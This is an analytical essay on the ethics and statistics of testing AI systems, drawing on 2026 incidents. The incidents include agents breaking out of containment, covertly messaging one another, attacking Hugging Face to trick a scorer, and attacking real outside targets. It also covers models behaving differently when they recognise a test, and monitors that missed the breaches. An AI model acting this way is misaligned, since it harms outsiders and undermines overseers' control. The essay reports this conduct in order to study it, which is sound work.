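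The report shows that OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day. The leaders handling the July problem hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

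Axios reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's own judgement varies slightly between two documents it published on the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter account that they "should have".

### What independent investigators found

OpenAI let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spend six days at the company investigating how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In the same report, Greenblatt (2026) estimates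 that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity.

METR's investigation found that the models that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had first reported that they were trying to obtain test solutions. Many agents already had a correct answer but had wrongly inferred that the scorer would reject it because of how they had got it. The attack gained them nothing in the test. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed their main motive.

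METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that the report mentions every important removal. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR says that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

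More seriously, the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of the company's own investigation. The outside findings are good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but they do not independently explain why people at OpenAI let the test continue after the June alert, which is what someone writing an ethical impact assessment would most want to know.

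The British and Anthropic cases have had less outside scrutiny. Both organisations announced plans for a METR review, but as of late October 2026 it is unclear whether METR has completed either one. Two further analyses of the British incident appeared on 23 October, both from the parties involved. AISI (2026) investigated AISI's own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns Anthropic's model and calls AISI's work an independent report. AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it was involved in the decision to open the internet connection.

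Other incidents occurred in the same months. Kumari mentions one in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. It involved Meta's model Muse Spark and exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* includes Google among the developers that have disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by AI agents, though that category is broader than tests that reached outsiders.

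### When the exposure was deliberate

An assessment had the best chance of preventing the British incident, because the danger came from a decision that AISI had made and could have explained. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes from AISI's technical report that the agents were never explicitly told what they must not do on the internet. They also had open access to it, so the honest answer to the question about scope would have been anyone they could reach online.

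The question about alternatives would have helped even more. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so a reviewer could have asked why this test didn't have them, without foreseeing that an agent would invent people to deceive a maintainer. If the agents needed the internet to download tools, AISI could have given them the tools or access to a few approved sites.

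The question about purpose would not have exposed the problem. Comparing two cyber ranges is a good reason to run a test, and so is finding out what models can do before criminals find out, so a reviewer might have approved the plan on that basis.

An outside reviewer might also have missed the problem. AISI describes its configuration as common practice in evaluating advanced models, so a reviewer from the same field could easily have thought it normal. This is a reason to include someone from outside the field, such as an open-source maintainer, who has less reason to think so.

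Even a good review could have gone out of date. AISI's decision to allow internet access may have been right for the models it had in mind at the time. The problem was that the permission stayed in force as the models became more capable. One remedy would be to record which model each risk judgement was made for, and to let the judgement lapse when a more capable model is added to the test. The dated entries in Leslie's template for public-sector teams would make an old judgement easier to spot, but someone must still be made responsible for renewing it.

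AISI has adopted part of this remedy. Its cyber ranges used to have internet access by default, and staff must now justify it. This is an improvement because someone has to think about the risk before each test. Staff could still reuse an old justification, so the reviewer should ask what has changed since it was written.

### When somebody misconfigured the test

A written assessment might not have helped Anthropic and Irregular much. Both companies would presumably have stated in it that the models couldn't reach real systems. That was false, and having both companies sign the statement might have made everyone more confident in it.

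The question about responsibilities would have been more useful, provided that the reviewer wanted evidence as well as a name. The evidence would need to show who had checked that the machines were cut off from the internet, when, and how. When two companies are involved, each can easily assume that the other has checked. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet connection before the evaluations began would have helped to reveal the problem. Among several new conditions, it now asks outside evaluators to verify isolation before every evaluation.

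The question about affected parties could have prevented the most serious of the three incidents. A quick search would have shown that the fictional company had the same name as a real website. The model might still have found something else to attack, but the test wouldn't have given it the name of a real target.

Asking about the harm of running the test would probably have made no difference, because the team believed that everything in the environment was fictional, and an assessor who accepted that would have found little to worry about. A better assessment would require the team to say what the agent would do next if the environment turned out to be connected to the internet. A model instructed to break into a company would very likely try to break into a real one.

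A short trial would have given false reassurance, because the events occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If they had been spread evenly, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had roughly a 4 per cent chance of including one. They were concentrated in particular exercises, so a trial of any other exercise would have found none. Checking the connection directly takes fewer resources and is far more reliable.

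### When nobody knew about the flaw

No question in an assessment would have revealed the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. The company had tested the environment, and even the software's maker didn't know about them. A reviewer could have asked for more testing, but no one can say whether that would have found the flaws.

An assessor could still have asked what would happen if the barrier failed. OpenAI already used software to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of trouble on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be too favourable, because OpenAI made the estimate itself, with hindsight, and based it on a newer system. Still, it suggests that one of the tests that most needed this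 precaution lacked it.

The question about stopping conditions would have mattered most. Staff who investigated the June alert found an improvised message board. If OpenAI had agreed in advance to halt cyber tests whenever an agent gained forbidden internet access or communicated with agents it was supposed to be isolated from, that discovery would have ended the run. Staff would only have needed to see that one of the agreed conditions had occurred, even if they didn't understand the whole danger.

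OpenAI needed to reconsider the test as well as stop it. It interrupted its work in July, repaired the service and restarted, but the agents found another way out. The particular flaw was new, but by then the company had good evidence against the general assumption that these agents would stay inside. As in the British case, an earlier judgement about risk stayed in force after the facts had changed. A condition for stopping should therefore come with a condition for restarting, such as a reviewer's decision that the original assumption still holds. OpenAI has since announced clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart.

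### Impossible tasks and written limits

Agents that couldn't finish their tasks played a part in all three cases. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. In two of Anthropic's incidents, its models looked elsewhere when they had trouble reaching the intended target. At AISI, some misconfigured instructions led agents to conclude that the task had no solution within the permitted scope.

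Difficulty doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI found the same kind in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Testers also need hard tasks to find the upper limit of what a model can do, but they can check that each task has a solution and give the agent a permitted way to give up. An assessment should cover both precautions under the harms of running the test.

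Testers can also write the limits of the test into the model's instructions, but they shouldn't rely on this for containment. In July Anthropic thought its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in and out of scope. But in later AISI experiments, researchers put Mythos 5 in a simulated version of the British test and edited the summary of its earlier actions to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. The Indian Express reports that the rate of attacks didn't fall.

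These findings can both be right, since telling a model that a person is real is different from ordering it to leave the person alone. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. But that reduction still leaves some failures when testers run thousands of agents, and the next model may respond differently. Testers therefore need to enforce the scope of a test technically as well as describe it clearly.

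### Whether the test did its job

AISI defends the test in its incident report, calling what happened "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", so that people can address it before more capable models come into wide use. This defence has considerable merit. AISI had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It is better for testers to discover such behaviour and disclose it publicly within days than for a company to discover it after giving an agent access to its customers.

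However, AISI discovered this behaviour by accident while comparing two cyber ranges. Nobody was watching for agents that contacted strangers. A general security alert revealed the behaviour after three days, and a maintainer had to refuse the code to prevent something worse. The fact that the discovery was useful doesn't show that the risk was acceptable beforehand, and neither would a harmless outcome. The people the agent contacted also had no say in whether to bear that risk for the sake of better knowledge.

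It also matters whether AISI could have learned the same thing without involving strangers. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduced much of the behaviour in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's separate analysis, the model began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the original run, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

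A defender of the original test could object that AISI knew which situation to simulate only because the real incident had happened. A simulation's result is also easier to dismiss, because critics can say the model knew its victims weren't real. Järviniemi and colleagues partly answer this second objection. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and they advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Evaluators who follow that advice have less need to put real people at risk to produce convincing evidence. AISI's reply therefore strongly supports testing dangerous models, but gives little support for allowing them open internet access.

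AISI cautions that it observed a small number of events under very specific conditions, and doesn't know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The later experiments produced similar results in models from other developers, so the problem isn't confined to Mythos 5, but they don't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

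The three cases don't provide a general rate either. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. The two organisations counted different things, and AISI had given every agent internet access. Anthropic's figure also comes from a search it ran only because another company had disclosed an incident, and two of the organisations concerned hadn't noticed anything, so there may well be other cases that nobody has looked for. An assessor can use the known cases to decide which failures to plan for, but should not put either number into a new assessment as the probability that an agent will misbehave.

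## The harm done by a wrong test result

A wrong test result is either a false alarm about a safe system or a missed danger in an unsafe one. To know whether a result was wrong, the team has to write down before the test what would count as dangerous. Otherwise anyone can defend the result afterwards by changing the definition. For a cyber test, the team might define a model as dangerous if it can break into a defended company network without human help.

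### Who bears each error

Users often lose the most from a false alarm. Suppose a test wrongly indicates that a model can carry out cyberattacks on its own, and the developer withholds the model. A hospital's two-person security team loses a tool it would have used to find holes in its own network. The developer loses income and may spend weeks building safeguards against a problem that doesn't exist. Officials who acted on the warning may take the next one less seriously.

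When a test misses a danger, the harm falls mainly on people with no connection to the developer. If a model passes its tests and a criminal then uses it to break into a company, the company's customers lose their data, although they never chose the model and may never have heard of it. The developer can also suffer through lawsuits and lost trust, but it rarely bears the whole loss.

Either error misleads the public, and so can a careless explanation of what a test found. In July 2026 Anthropic stated that its models had attacked real organisations because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in an assessment published in September, and admitted that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what a model believed from what the model wrote. Readers had reason to blame the attacks on little more than a network setting for about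 a month, until the company first acknowledged faults in the models themselves.

The September assessment also reports that Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that its models had faults this severe. The company had never tested the models on a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to attack anything, so the oversight may have harmed few users. But an outside evaluator that relied on a reassuring audit would have had less reason to tighten its own containment.

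### When to hold a system back

Which error to risk depends on how likely the danger is and on how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_MD the cost of a missed danger. Releasing the system has an expected cost of p × C_MD. Holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Holding back is therefore the cheaper choice when

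p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_MD)

If a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should hold back any system with more than a 1 in 51 (1.96 per cent) chance of being dangerous. A system that is 98 per cent likely to be safe should therefore be held back, because its 2 per cent risk is just above that threshold.

To see what a test contributes, suppose that 5 per cent of systems like this one are dangerous. This figure is the prior, the probability before anyone sees the result, and at 5 per cent the rule holds the system back. The test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that it raises the alarm for 80 per cent of dangerous systems. Its specificity is 90 per cent, meaning that it clears 90 per cent of safe ones. All these inputs are illustrative, and no one has measured them for a real system. For 1,000 such systems, 50 of them dangerous, the results would be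 as follows, with a weaker test for comparison:

| Sensitivity of the test | Dangerous, alarm | Dangerous, missed | Safe, alarm | Safe, cleared | Probability of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 855 | 10/865 = 1.2% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 95 | 855 | 25/880 = 2.8% |

With the better test, a clean result brings the probability that the system is dangerous below the 1.96 per cent threshold, and the developer can release it. With the weaker test, the probability stays above the threshold, so a clean result doesn't change the decision. A test needs a sensitivity of about 66 per cent for a clean result to permit release. The prior matters just as much. If 10 per cent of such systems were dangerous, a clean result from the better test would leave a probability of 2.4 per cent, which is too high for release.

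Sensitivity is hard to measure because the team needs systems it already knows are dangerous. One option is to train such a system deliberately. Anthropic trained a model on 80 practice environments where it could cheat, and in simulations the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. A team could run its own test on a model like this and see whether the test detects the problem. But a model trained to misbehave may do so more openly than one that acquired the same fault by accident, so the estimate of sensitivity will probably be too high.

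The rule also simplifies the choice by leaving out other options, such as adding safeguards or releasing a system to a few customers first, each of which has its own costs. A harder problem arises when people refuse to assign a finite cost to a catastrophe. If C_MD is unlimited, the threshold is zero and no test could ever clear a system. Someone who holds that view should say so at the start, because the test result can't affect the decision.

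### Who may set the costs

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that in studies of harmful uplift, a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. That seems right when the feared harm is a pandemic and a false alarm would delay a product. But the argument doesn't establish whether a missed danger does 5 or 500 times as much harm, and the decision can depend on that number.

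In the example, a clean result from the better test justifies release as long as a missed danger does no more than about 85 times as much harm as a false alarm. For the weaker test, the limit is about 34. Two people who put the ratio at 40 and 80 therefore don't need to settle their disagreement, because both would accept a clean result from the better test and reject one from the weaker test. A team can avoid much of the dispute by working out these limits first and then checking whether members' estimates fall on different sides of them.

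The developer shouldn't decide alone how to weigh false alarms against missed dangers, because it bears much of the harm from a false alarm, while strangers bear most of the harm from a missed danger. The reviewer may be biased too. If everyone will blame the reviewer for a disaster and nobody will blame them for withholding a useful system, they have a reason to exaggerate the harm of a missed danger. Users who would benefit and people who might be attacked both need someone to argue for them. Where the harm could reach a whole population, there is a good case for a public authority to set the weights, since it answers to both groups.

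This is an inference from who gains and who loses, not established practice. Whoever decides, the team should record a range for the ratio, with reasons, before it sees any results, because a developer who first estimates the harm of a false alarm after an alarm is likely to estimate it as very high.

### Correct alarms that people dismiss

The better test in the example raises 135 alarms, and 95 of them are false. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 70 per cent of the time, so reviewers could easily get into the habit of doing this. The rule doesn't permit it, because a flagged system still has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous.

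Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Training environments are practice tasks with automatic scoring on which a model learns. If a flaw lets the model score well without doing the task, the model may learn to cheat. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and a person ruled on each flag. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

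In April Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and reinstated them only after repairs. It has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It hasn't published how many flags its reviewers wrongly dismissed, so outsiders can't calculate the error rate.

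It is also unclear how much harm the dismissals did. Dismissing a flag could plausibly have led to an intrusion into a company's database, but this link is unproven. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the attacks on outside organisations, and the model it deliberately trained on such environments supports this suspicion. However, its September assessment found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the rate of such reasoning didn't rise during the training runs it examined.

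An ethical impact assessment should treat the people who rule on alarms as part of the test. If reviewers dismiss a quarter of the correct alarms in the example, sensitivity falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Even if they identified every false alarm, a system they cleared would have a 2.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, so the rule would hold it back. As a simple check, a second person can re-examine a sample of dismissed alarms without knowing the first person's reasons.

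The problem remains when software replaces the people. Anthropic later tried several monitors on the transcripts of its incidents. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. The live monitors that can block an action caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after it knew what to look for.

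### What a small number of runs can miss

A team that sees no bad behaviour in 20 runs hasn't shown that the behaviour never occurs. If it occurs at a rate r and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − r)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the highest rate that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, and it is close to 3/n unless n is very small. Seeing none in 20 runs is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 15 per cent (14 per cent by the exact formula), and seeing none in 1,000 runs with a rate of up to 0.3 per cent. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, the system would fail about 3,000 times in a million similar tasks.

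In the British test of 2026, agents left the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. At that rate, a team that did 20 runs would miss this behaviour entirely about 18 per cent of the time. It would need about 36 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

The number of runs therefore determines the sensitivity of a test. If a single out-of-scope run counts as an alarm, 20 runs at this rate give a sensitivity of 82 per cent, and eight runs give about 50 per cent. These figures are close to the sensitivities of the two tests in the worked example. Cutting the test from 20 runs to eight, perhaps to save a day of computing, would mean that a clean result no longer justified release.

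The figure of 8.2 per cent is also an average over seven very different models. Mythos 5 produced nine of the ten positive results in only 43 attempts, while the other six models together produced one in 79 attempts. Twenty runs would have produced no positive results about 1 per cent of the time for Mythos 5, compared with about 77 per cent for the other models taken together. A team that used the pooled rate to plan a test would do more runs than it needed for Mythos 5 and far too few for the rest.

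All these calculations assume that the runs are independent, like coin tosses, but real runs aren't. They use the same model, usually with the same instructions, in copies of the same environment. A misconfigured network affects every run that uses it. For example, four of the runs behind Anthropic's incidents were repetitions of one exercise, and a single partner had built all the exercises involved. Agents may also influence one another, as OpenAI's did when they exchanged messages.

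Survey statisticians correct for this by estimating an effective sample size. If a team runs each task m times, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes for one task are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then n total runs are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 tasks, ten runs of each and a ρ of 0.5, again an illustrative number, the 200 runs are equivalent to about 36. The upper bound after a clean result rises from 1.5 to about 8 per cent. The team would learn much more from 200 runs spread over 200 different tasks, though writing that many good tasks takes a lot of work.

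More runs don't help if the team fails to notice what happened in them. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that had also had internet access. When the company examined these in August, it found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January 2026, months before any of the incidents Anthropic had disclosed in July. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million flagged by the first stage, and found nothing else as serious. This search provides much better evidence than the July count, but it depends on how well one Claude model recognises misconduct by another.

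### An uplift trial with nine successes

Small numbers can mislead in studies of people too. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with complex biology in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these, 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

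The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it, so they do not establish that the models gave no help.

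The trial was too small because the tasks proved too hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, an effect that might well matter. In the terms of the worked example, that chance is the test's sensitivity.

Other results in the trial suggest some uplift. In the AI group 68.8 per cent completed the cell-growing task, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, because so few people had finished, and the interval is wide enough that AI may have had no effect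 or even reduced success. Reporting "a 42 per cent uplift" as a finding would therefore risk a false alarm, while reporting "no uplift" would risk missing a danger.

Instead of reporting "no significant difference", Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers state in advance the smallest effect that would worry them and use an equivalence test to check whether the data exclude it. They also want studies large enough to detect such an effect 95 per cent of the time. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase. Both of Hong and colleagues' intervals lie well below that, so the trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make novices five times as successful at this work. Whether fivefold is the right threshold depends on how much harm a smaller increase would do. If the true effect were at the top of the interval, more than twice as many novices would succeed,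 which some people would find alarming enough.

The trial also doesn't show that a different model or a more skilled user would pose no risk. Its newest models date from August 2025, and participants received them only in the last weeks. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

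Negative results are hard to interpret because a test can miss a capability that the model has. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of Minecraft, which GPT-4 appeared unable to play until researchers built suitable software around the model. Testers can miss a dangerous capability in the same way if they don't try hard enough to draw it out. The forum post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of underestimating their models in this way, and of publishing too little for outsiders to judge by how much. A team can reduce the danger by agreeing before the test on the wording it will publish if it finds nothing, including the size of effect it could have missed and the methods it didn't try.

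### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual, as a person may when an inspector is watching. Models are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

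However, these models were answering a direct question about whether they were being tested. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise, or may recognise the test and behave the same way. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which aspect of awareness they measured. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to examine a result more closely, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

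*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed direct evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their reasoning mentioned a test, but Aranguri and Bloom found that such mentions made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more harmful requests. Schoen and colleagues raised safety scores by training models on documents about how tests work, although those models never mentioned being tested.

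*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, shows how hard it is to tell whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it was being tested and in 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, simulated tests would make this model look safer than it is. But an especially obvious hazard might both look like a test and make the model less likely to act unsafely, in which case suspicion would not explain the difference. *SayDo* finds that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model's reasoning included the possibility that it should refuse and a guess that the test "probably wants the pour done", and the model went ahead with the pour.

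The kind of test a model takes a request to be may matter more than whether it recognizes a test at all. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports an experiment on a single model, Qwen3-32B. When the model's reasoning treated a harmful request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Recognizing a test can therefore make either a missed danger or a false alarm more likely.

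A test could raise a false alarm if a model misbehaves only because nothing in the simulation is real. Anthropic faced this possibility when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved in similar ways in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far these rates apply to the real world.

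The original incident is a good reason not to dismiss them. Mythos 5 had also written repeatedly that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Testers can search a model's reasoning for remarks about tests, but *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that this misses any recognition that the model acts on without writing it down. Testers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed features linked to fake or suspicious content, and the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests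 that the unaltered model had looked better than it was, though the suppression itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which many outside evaluators don't have.

Sometimes the honest course is to report no result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. An ethical impact assessment should specify in advance what follows from such an outcome. In the worked example, the probability of danger stays at 5 per cent if the test gives no usable result, and the developer should keep holding the system back.

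## Deciding whether a test is worth its risks

A test can harm people while it runs and still give no usable result. Whoever approves it has to judge beforehand whether the possible knowledge is worth the possible harm. Gupta and colleagues treat this as a choice between possible tests and express it as a formula.

### The formula and an example

A team chooses from a set A of possible evaluations. The utility of an evaluation a, meaning how good a choice it is overall, is

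u(a) = E[IG(a)] − Σⱼ wⱼ E[EHⱼ(a)] − E[cost(a)]

IG(a) is the information gain, or what the team learns about the gap between how the system behaves and how it should behave. EHⱼ(a) is the ethical harm the evaluation does to a value j, such as privacy or fairness, and wⱼ is the weight the team gives that value. The cost is money, staff and time. The team has to forecast all these quantities before it runs anything, so the formula uses the expectation E, an average over everything that might happen. The best evaluation is the one with the highest utility.

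A team using the formula should include "no test" as an option with a utility of zero. Otherwise it will choose the least bad test even when every test would do more harm than good.

Gupta and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Facebook changed how the news feed ranked posts for more than 600,000 people, without their knowledge, for a week in January 2012. The experiment provided information about the ranking algorithm and about whether emotions spread between friends. The harm was disputed. Critics objected that Facebook had given some people a feed likely to make them feel worse. Defenders replied that people accept it when a company gives everyone either version of a product, and object only when it compares the two. Earlier research had suggested that friends' happy posts can cause envy, so it wasn't obvious which feed was worse.

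Facebook could have reduced the harm by asking people whether they wanted to take part, but it would have learned less, because volunteers may differ from other users. The formula doesn't settle whether the harm was serious enough to justify learning less. It does show that the two sides disagreed about EH, and that more data about the algorithm wouldn't have ended the argument.

### What the information is worth

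Information and harm are hard to compare because they have no common unit. Gupta and colleagues suggest valuing information by what the team does with it. The gain from an evaluation is then the difference in value between taking the best action after seeing the result and taking no action.

A developer deciding whether to release a system can calculate this with the illustrative numbers used above, in which a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit, a missed danger causes a loss of 50, and 5 per cent of such systems are dangerous. Without a test, the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units from releasing the system and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from holding it back, so the developer holds it back. Both tests below clear 90 per cent of safe systems.

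| Test | Best policy | Expected cost | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hold back | 0.95 | – |
| 80% sensitivity | Release after a clean result, otherwise hold back | 0.095 × 1 + 0.010 × 50 = 0.595 | 0.355 |
| 50% sensitivity | Hold back whatever the result | 0.95 | 0 |

The better test is worth 0.355 units because it lets the developer release most of the safe systems and few of the dangerous ones. With the weaker test, releasing after a clean result would lead to an expected loss of 0.095 × 1 + 0.025 × 50 = 1.345 units, which is more than the loss from holding everything back. The developer should therefore ignore the result, so the weaker test is worth nothing for this decision. Even a perfect test would be worth only 0.95 units, so this decision can't justify a test that is expected to do more harm than that.

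A team should compare a test with the best choice it could make without one, or it will credit the test with benefits it could get without testing. If "no action" means releasing the system unchanged, the weaker test appears to be worth 2.5 − 0.95 = 1.55 units. But the developer could have had that whole benefit by holding the system back without testing it.

A test too weak to change a decision therefore can't justify any harm on the basis of that decision alone, but it may still be useful in combination with other tests. If two tests with 50 per cent sensitivity make their errors independently, two clean results reduce the probability of danger to 1.6 per cent, which is low enough for release, and the pair is worth about 0.14 units. A reviewer should therefore consider tests together when one decision depends on all of them. Running the same weak test twice wouldn't help much, because it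 would probably miss the same things.

### What the calculation leaves out

Adding up harms conceals who bears them. Gupta and colleagues point out that two evaluations can do the same total harm but distribute it very differently. A loss of 0.2 units might be a slightly worse month for a hundred well-paid employees or a ruined year for one volunteer. Benefits can be uneven too. They cite an analysis of 130 approved medical AI devices, 93 of which hadn't been assessed at more than one site, so patients elsewhere had less reason to trust the results. A team can partly correct for this unevenness by estimating harm and benefit separately for each party on its map.

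Consent is harder to include. A team could give extra weight to harm done to people who never agreed to it, but a sufficiently informative test would still outweigh that harm. Gupta and colleagues mention the alternative of setting a fixed limit on expected harm, however informative the test is. That seems better for people who haven't consented, because their interests shouldn't be traded for information. The limit also shouldn't depend only on an average, which can hide a small chance of disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers the whole range of possible outcomes for a power plant and adds safety margins where it is uncertain about them.

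The calculation also omits knowledge that is useful for other decisions. A test that won't affect the release of one model may help its developer to design safeguards, to warn other developers or to build better tests, and some good research has no other justification. But almost any experiment teaches somebody something, so a team could use this argument to excuse any harm. Before the test begins, the team should state in its assessment which other decision the results would inform and who would make it.

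### Live internet access or a simulation

The older ideas of necessity and proportionality help when estimates of a test's risks and benefits are poor. A risky test is necessary if no safer one would answer the question well enough. It is proportionate if the harm it may do isn't excessive for what researchers are likely to learn from it. A necessary test can still be disproportionate if the only way to answer the question is too harmful.

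*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) starts from sixteen conditions for responsible experiments with new technology, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel derived from the ethics of research on people. The first condition is that researchers have no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. Others require researchers to contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, scale up gradually and be willing to stop.

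A team that wants to know whether an agent will attack strangers' computers can give the agent live internet access, as the British institute did, or build a closed simulation of the internet. The argument for live access is realism. Microsoft ran user studies and stress tests on its chatbot Tay before putting it on Twitter in 2016, but had to remove it within 24 hours because of a vulnerability they hadn't revealed. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research describes how difficult it is to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting.

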